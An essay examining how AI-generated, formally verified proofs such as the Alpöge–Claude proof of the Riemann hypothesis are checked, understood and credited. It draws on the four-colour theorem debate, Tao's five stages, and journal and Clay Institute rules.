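A reviewer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) asks two models to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the two claims cannot both be true. For a disputed step in a proof, the claims might be that a sum is finite and that it is infinite. The test cannot detect a mistake that both models make consistently, such as accepting that an infinite sum is finite and rejecting that it is infinite.

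The same work tested probes, which read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Two models' written answers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while their probes both accepted 9.1%. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

### Which methods have reached research mathematics

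Several AI systems for research mathematics use a simpler method than debate: one model writes a proof, another criticises it and the first revises it. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of this kind that took part in First Proof. Its critic normally remembers earlier versions of the proof so that it can follow the changes, but the system regularly clears this memory. The system returns a proof only after a critic with no memory of earlier versions has accepted it. This gives the proof a fresh reading, but the model that reads it may have the same weaknesses as the others.

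*Turing Agent* (2026) surveys other systems for research problems. Two of them, Danus and Ansatz, keep a shared record of intermediate results for later attempts. Both add a result once a language model has approved it, without a formal proof, so a mistaken approval could affect everything built on that result. To make such approvals more reliable, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) proposes making the checker write out each step in full and name the theorems it uses, instead of just looking for errors.

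The other methods have had less demanding tests. The debate experiments above used general science questions, programming problems, puzzles and mathematics problems with known answers, and the prover–verifier experiments used school and competition problems. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. support their protocols with theorems rather than trials on real proofs.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) uses a critic model and Lean to formalise research papers. The critic generates questions about a written proof, and another model answers them from the source paper and rewrites the unclear passages. When the critic generates no more questions, the system breaks the proof into small lemmas and tries to prove each one in Lean. If the critic misses an error, the system may spend time trying to prove a false lemma, but Lean's kernel will not accept a proof of it.

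## Whether a proof that nobody understands should be accepted

The dispute over the Alpöge–Claude proof is mostly about what a proof has to provide, besides showing that RH is true, before mathematicians accept it. "Accept" can mean believing the theorem, using it in other work, publishing the proof in a journal, or awarding a prize for it. Someone can consistently do the first two and refuse to do the others.

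### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers argued about a similar case almost fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that any map that needs five colours and contains one of those arrangements can be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. The computer's part took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could realistically repeat it by hand.

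Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed the meaning of "proof". He held that a proof had previously had to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look it over and check it. The new proof was convincing but not surveyable. Tymoczko regarded the computer's work as a kind of experiment, so that mathematicians knew the theorem partly from observation, as physicists know their results. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects surveyability with Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom it meant that people could recognise and reproduce a proof, even a long or difficult one.

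Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who begins to leave out his proofs and report only that he has checked them. Simon's reputation is so high that other Martians accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, a computer only gives them a new way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs with long calculations already depend on trusting whoever did them, and E. R. Swart argued that computers are better than people at checking many routine cases. Later developments support these replies. Rocq has since verified a formal version of the four-colour proof, and another program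 can check every step of a Lean proof, which was not possible with Simon's reports.

But the replies do not address a complaint that the geometer William Thurston made in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people understand and think more clearly.

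Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Other mathematicians soon left the field, partly because they expected him to solve everything in it. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking, and that field grew. This is one person's account of two fields, but it suggests that correct proofs that few people understand can leave a subject worse off.

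### What a checked proof settles

Thomas Hales has experienced how unsatisfactory refereeing can be without formal checking. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on large computer calculations. Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that a panel of 12 referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. The later formal proof took about 20 years of work in total and settled what the referees could not. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilisation. By that standard, the Alpöge–Claude proof is better established than most published theorems.

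A certified theorem is also useful before anybody understands its proof. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof confirms hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a certificate for the proof but still looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard, whose four questions the communities used, told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard is also wary of formalising for its own sake. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but fear that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

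What later happened to Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of GRH, written without AI, shows why they still value the certificate, since a text that people can read and discuss may prove nothing. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents formalised the proof in Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to GRH itself. Many of the false statements may be small slips, but the last problem is fatal, because an argument cannot assume what it sets out to prove.

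### Intelligibility as part of proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should expect more from a proof than correctness. Proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and to prove a new theorem somebody had to grasp the ideas that make it true. Proofs also let people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, because a reader can in principle check the argument alone. De Toffoli and Duede accept that written proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually say such proofs are still trustworthy because somebody could turn them into formal ones. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink that ideal.

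*Epistemic Value of Proof* treats formal correctness as secondary to what proofs are for, and denies that it is the ideal that guides mathematicians in developing and presenting arguments. This may describe how mathematicians work, but Masullo's manuscript shows that they still need correctness.

The point about testimony is weaker against the Alpöge–Claude proof than it first appears, because anyone can rerun the kernels. A reviewer who does so still relies on software that other people wrote, much as a reader who checks a 100-page paper relies on the theorems it cites. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields.

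Their point about insight is stronger, since checking a proof with a kernel doesn't show why RH is true. But "empty" is too harsh. Axiom extended the proof's method to new number fields within ten days, although AI did much of that work and few people understand it yet.

Benjamin Friedman's objection concerns the individual reader. His essay for Proofs and Prompts describes scepticism as a way to sharpen one's mental pictures, and borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can meet a circle in at most two points, and trying and failing to picture one that meets it in three helps you see why. Lean can reject a bad argument, but it cannot make that attempt for the reader.

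If knowing a theorem requires this kind of work, most mathematicians do not know many of the theorems they use. Friedman can accept that consequence because he still *believes* results checked in Lean. His argument is a good reason to study a proof, but not to stop relying on the theorem in the meantime.

Enayat retells an extreme version of this argument, which the philosopher Yehuda Rav made in 1999. Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could decide any mathematical question. He thought it would be a disaster, because proofs also contain the methods, distinctions and connections that lead to new mathematics. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, agreed with the mathematician Steven Strogatz that an oracle that only sorted theorems into true and false would not satisfy mathematicians.

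OpenAI's proof about Siegel zeros is a real example of what Rav meant. Its theorem was redundant, so an oracle confirming that it was true would have added nothing, but the proof's method led to the Alpöge–Claude proof. However, this example also shows that a formal proof differs from an oracle, because it contains all the steps, and somebody who studies them can find an idea that the proof's author did not point out.

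### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. He starts with the goal of solving as many as possible, and adds another goal each time he finds that something useless could meet the existing ones. He ends with five stages, which he calls a pipeline. The Alpöge–Claude proof has passed through only some of them.

| Stage | Alpöge–Claude proof in early December 2026 |
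|---|---|
| Generation: somebody finds a proof | Complete |
| Verification: somebody confirms that it is correct | Complete |
| Exposition: somebody explains it clearly | Partial, since no written account fully explains the main estimate |
| Acceptance: other mathematicians digest it and use its ideas | Just beginning |
| Canonicalisation: textbooks absorb it in its best form | Not begun |

In the past, progress in finding, checking or explaining proofs usually brought progress in the other two, because a person who solved a hard problem normally had to understand the solution. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for new theorems and get explanations too. Tao argues that AI breaks this link by producing proofs faster than people can check them, and checked proofs faster than people can explain them, which he calls "proof indigestion". He considers explanation the most valuable stage,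 since it gives a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao's rule of thumb is that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it that is correct and credits earlier work properly. He adds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. "Incomplete" here means that the work of proving a theorem, as Tao understands it, is unfinished, since formal verification would have caught a missing step.

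A proof can also satisfy one part of the rule but not the other. OpenAI names no individual author on its paper about the Unique Games Conjecture, so it is unclear who would give the talk. Dana Moshkovitz, who did not write the paper, prepared a two-hour explanation of the proof. If her explanation succeeds, a human can explain the proof, even if its authors cannot. For a reader, whether somebody can explain the proof matters more than whether that person found it.

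A talk about a proof does not necessarily explain it either. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk at Cambridge packed the lecture theatre. The turnout shows how much mathematicians want to understand the proof, but a speaker would have to explain why the main estimate holds to meet Tao's standard.

Tao does not want to suppress formal proofs that nobody can yet explain. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry of results verified in Lean, and he serves on its scientific advisory board. A registry can record that a theorem has passed the second stage without implying that it has reached the third. This answers the objection that his rule would keep true and useful theorems from the people who need them.

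### When an AI also offers an explanation

The computer that checked Appel and Haken's cases in 1976 could not answer questions about them. Claude can, and it can also shorten a proof and explain it in writing, so an unreadable proof may not stay unreadable for long. Some of the length of the Alpöge–Claude proof was also a choice. Alpöge first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called that figure a joke, and puts the real one at about 60,000. Alpöge added that he had deliberately let the proof grow and expected most of it to be unnecessary, which the compact edition largely confirmed.

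Written accounts have become shorter too. McBurnett lists Michael Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account that Claude drafted under the direction of Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. The 73-page account states exactly which steps it does not verify.

But an AI's explanation brings back the problem that Tymoczko illustrated with Simon. Readers who can't follow or test the argument have to take the AI's word for why the main estimate holds, and AI explanations tend to cover such hard steps only briefly. The explanation is therefore less trustworthy than the formal proof, whereas in 1976 people trusted the written part of the argument more than the computer's part.

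An explanation drafted by an AI such as Claude could still meet De Toffoli and Duede's conditions if mathematicians can follow it, check it and share its ideas, because those conditions concern the proof and not who wrote it. A person can also meet Tao's standard by learning a proof from an AI and then giving the talk. Tao would still miss the account that human authors can give of their false starts and how they came to an idea, because AI systems reveal little about how they found a proof. Alpöge's published timeline supplies some of that history.

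### Questions of fact and questions of purpose

More evidence will settle some of these disagreements, such as whether understanding follows verification. The four-colour theorem is a discouraging precedent. In 1997, 21 years after the first proof, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler one, but it still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements. But in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, formalising Scholze's proof also simplified it. The Alpöge–Claude proof looks more like this second case so far, because its difficulty seems to lie in one estimate rather than in many unrelated cases, and people have already explained much of the argument around it. If specialists can explain that estimate in a few years, the complaint that nobody understands the proof will no longer apply.

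It is also a question of fact whether large numbers of verified proofs will drive people away from mathematics, as Thurston's theorems drove them away from foliations, and whether AI explanations will improve enough to prevent this.

Evidence cannot settle whether mathematics is mainly a source of reliable facts or a way for people to understand. Hales emphasises reliability and Thurston emphasises understanding, yet each could accept every fact the other cites. Their priorities suit different readers. A programmer who uses Miller's test only needs GRH to be true, while a student who hopes to prove something new about L-functions needs to understand how a proof of it works.

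People who agree that understanding is the goal may mean different things by it. Boston Review reports that philosophers have recently tried to define mathematical understanding but have not agreed on a definition. One definition is the ability to reconstruct the plan behind a proof, and another is the ability to carry out such reasoning successfully. A careful reader of Rubinstein's guide might understand the Alpöge–Claude proof in the first sense but not the second. A journal that required understanding for publication would have to choose between these definitions.

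What mathematicians should get credit for is also a question of values. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whom McBurnett quotes, compare theorems to gold in a city just visited by strangers with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it no longer works as money. They want mathematicians to earn recognition for explaining, teaching and judging mathematics instead. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, but says he held these views before then.

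### What journals and the Clay Institute require

The main international guidance is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Jarod Alper, Michael Barany, Alain Chavarri Villarello and colleagues. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration says that proofs give both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. It says that mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, and that only humans should receive credit and bear responsibility for a result. It also says that results should appear in peer-reviewed publications, and that a press release or blog post is not a substitute.

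The declaration takes a more cautious position than Tao on proofs that nobody understands. It suggests that professional organisations "might" require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI tools produce, and formal verification where appropriate. It does not deny that a verified proof without such a description is a proof. Neither Alpöge's code release nor OpenAI's papers meet the recommendation about peer review, and OpenAI's papers also name a company as their author.

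Alper and colleagues note that many journals and publishers already have their own guidelines on AI. In January 2023, the preprint site arXiv said that authors should report significant use of AI text generators, should not list one as an author, and are responsible for everything in a paper they sign. This policy concerns responsibility rather than understanding. An author could take responsibility for a formal proof by running the kernels and reading the statement, but would have to follow a written proof to take responsibility for it.

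The *Annals of Mathematics* has a policy for computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part in the usual way. They might not check the computer's part line by line, but they examine how the authors have guarded against errors. The Alpöge–Claude proof would do very well on its safeguards against errors, but it came with hardly any human part to referee.

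The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to each Millennium Prize Problem, had announced no decision about the Riemann hypothesis by 4 December 2026. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published that day, called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but considers their principles still valid.

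The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), adopted in 2018, sets out how a solution is judged without mentioning understanding. A solution must first appear in a suitable refereed publication, then survive at least two years of rigorous examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. As evidence of acceptance, the institute may consider independent articles and books, conferences and awards. If it decides the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field.

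The institute describes acceptance as something that "flows from understanding", so acceptance without understanding would not count, even though a literal reader could argue that mathematicians already accept the proof of RH. The institute can relax the conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and experts could easily give that advice based on the kernels' results. But the two-year wait would still apply, so a qualifying paper published at the end of 2026 could not win the prize before the end of 2028.

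The institute would also have to decide who deserves the money. The rules allow a prize for one person, or for several solvers or their heirs, with no obvious provision for an AI system. The institute must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it may include the author of those insights in the award. The paper on Siegel zeros, which names only OpenAI as its author, supplied one such insight.
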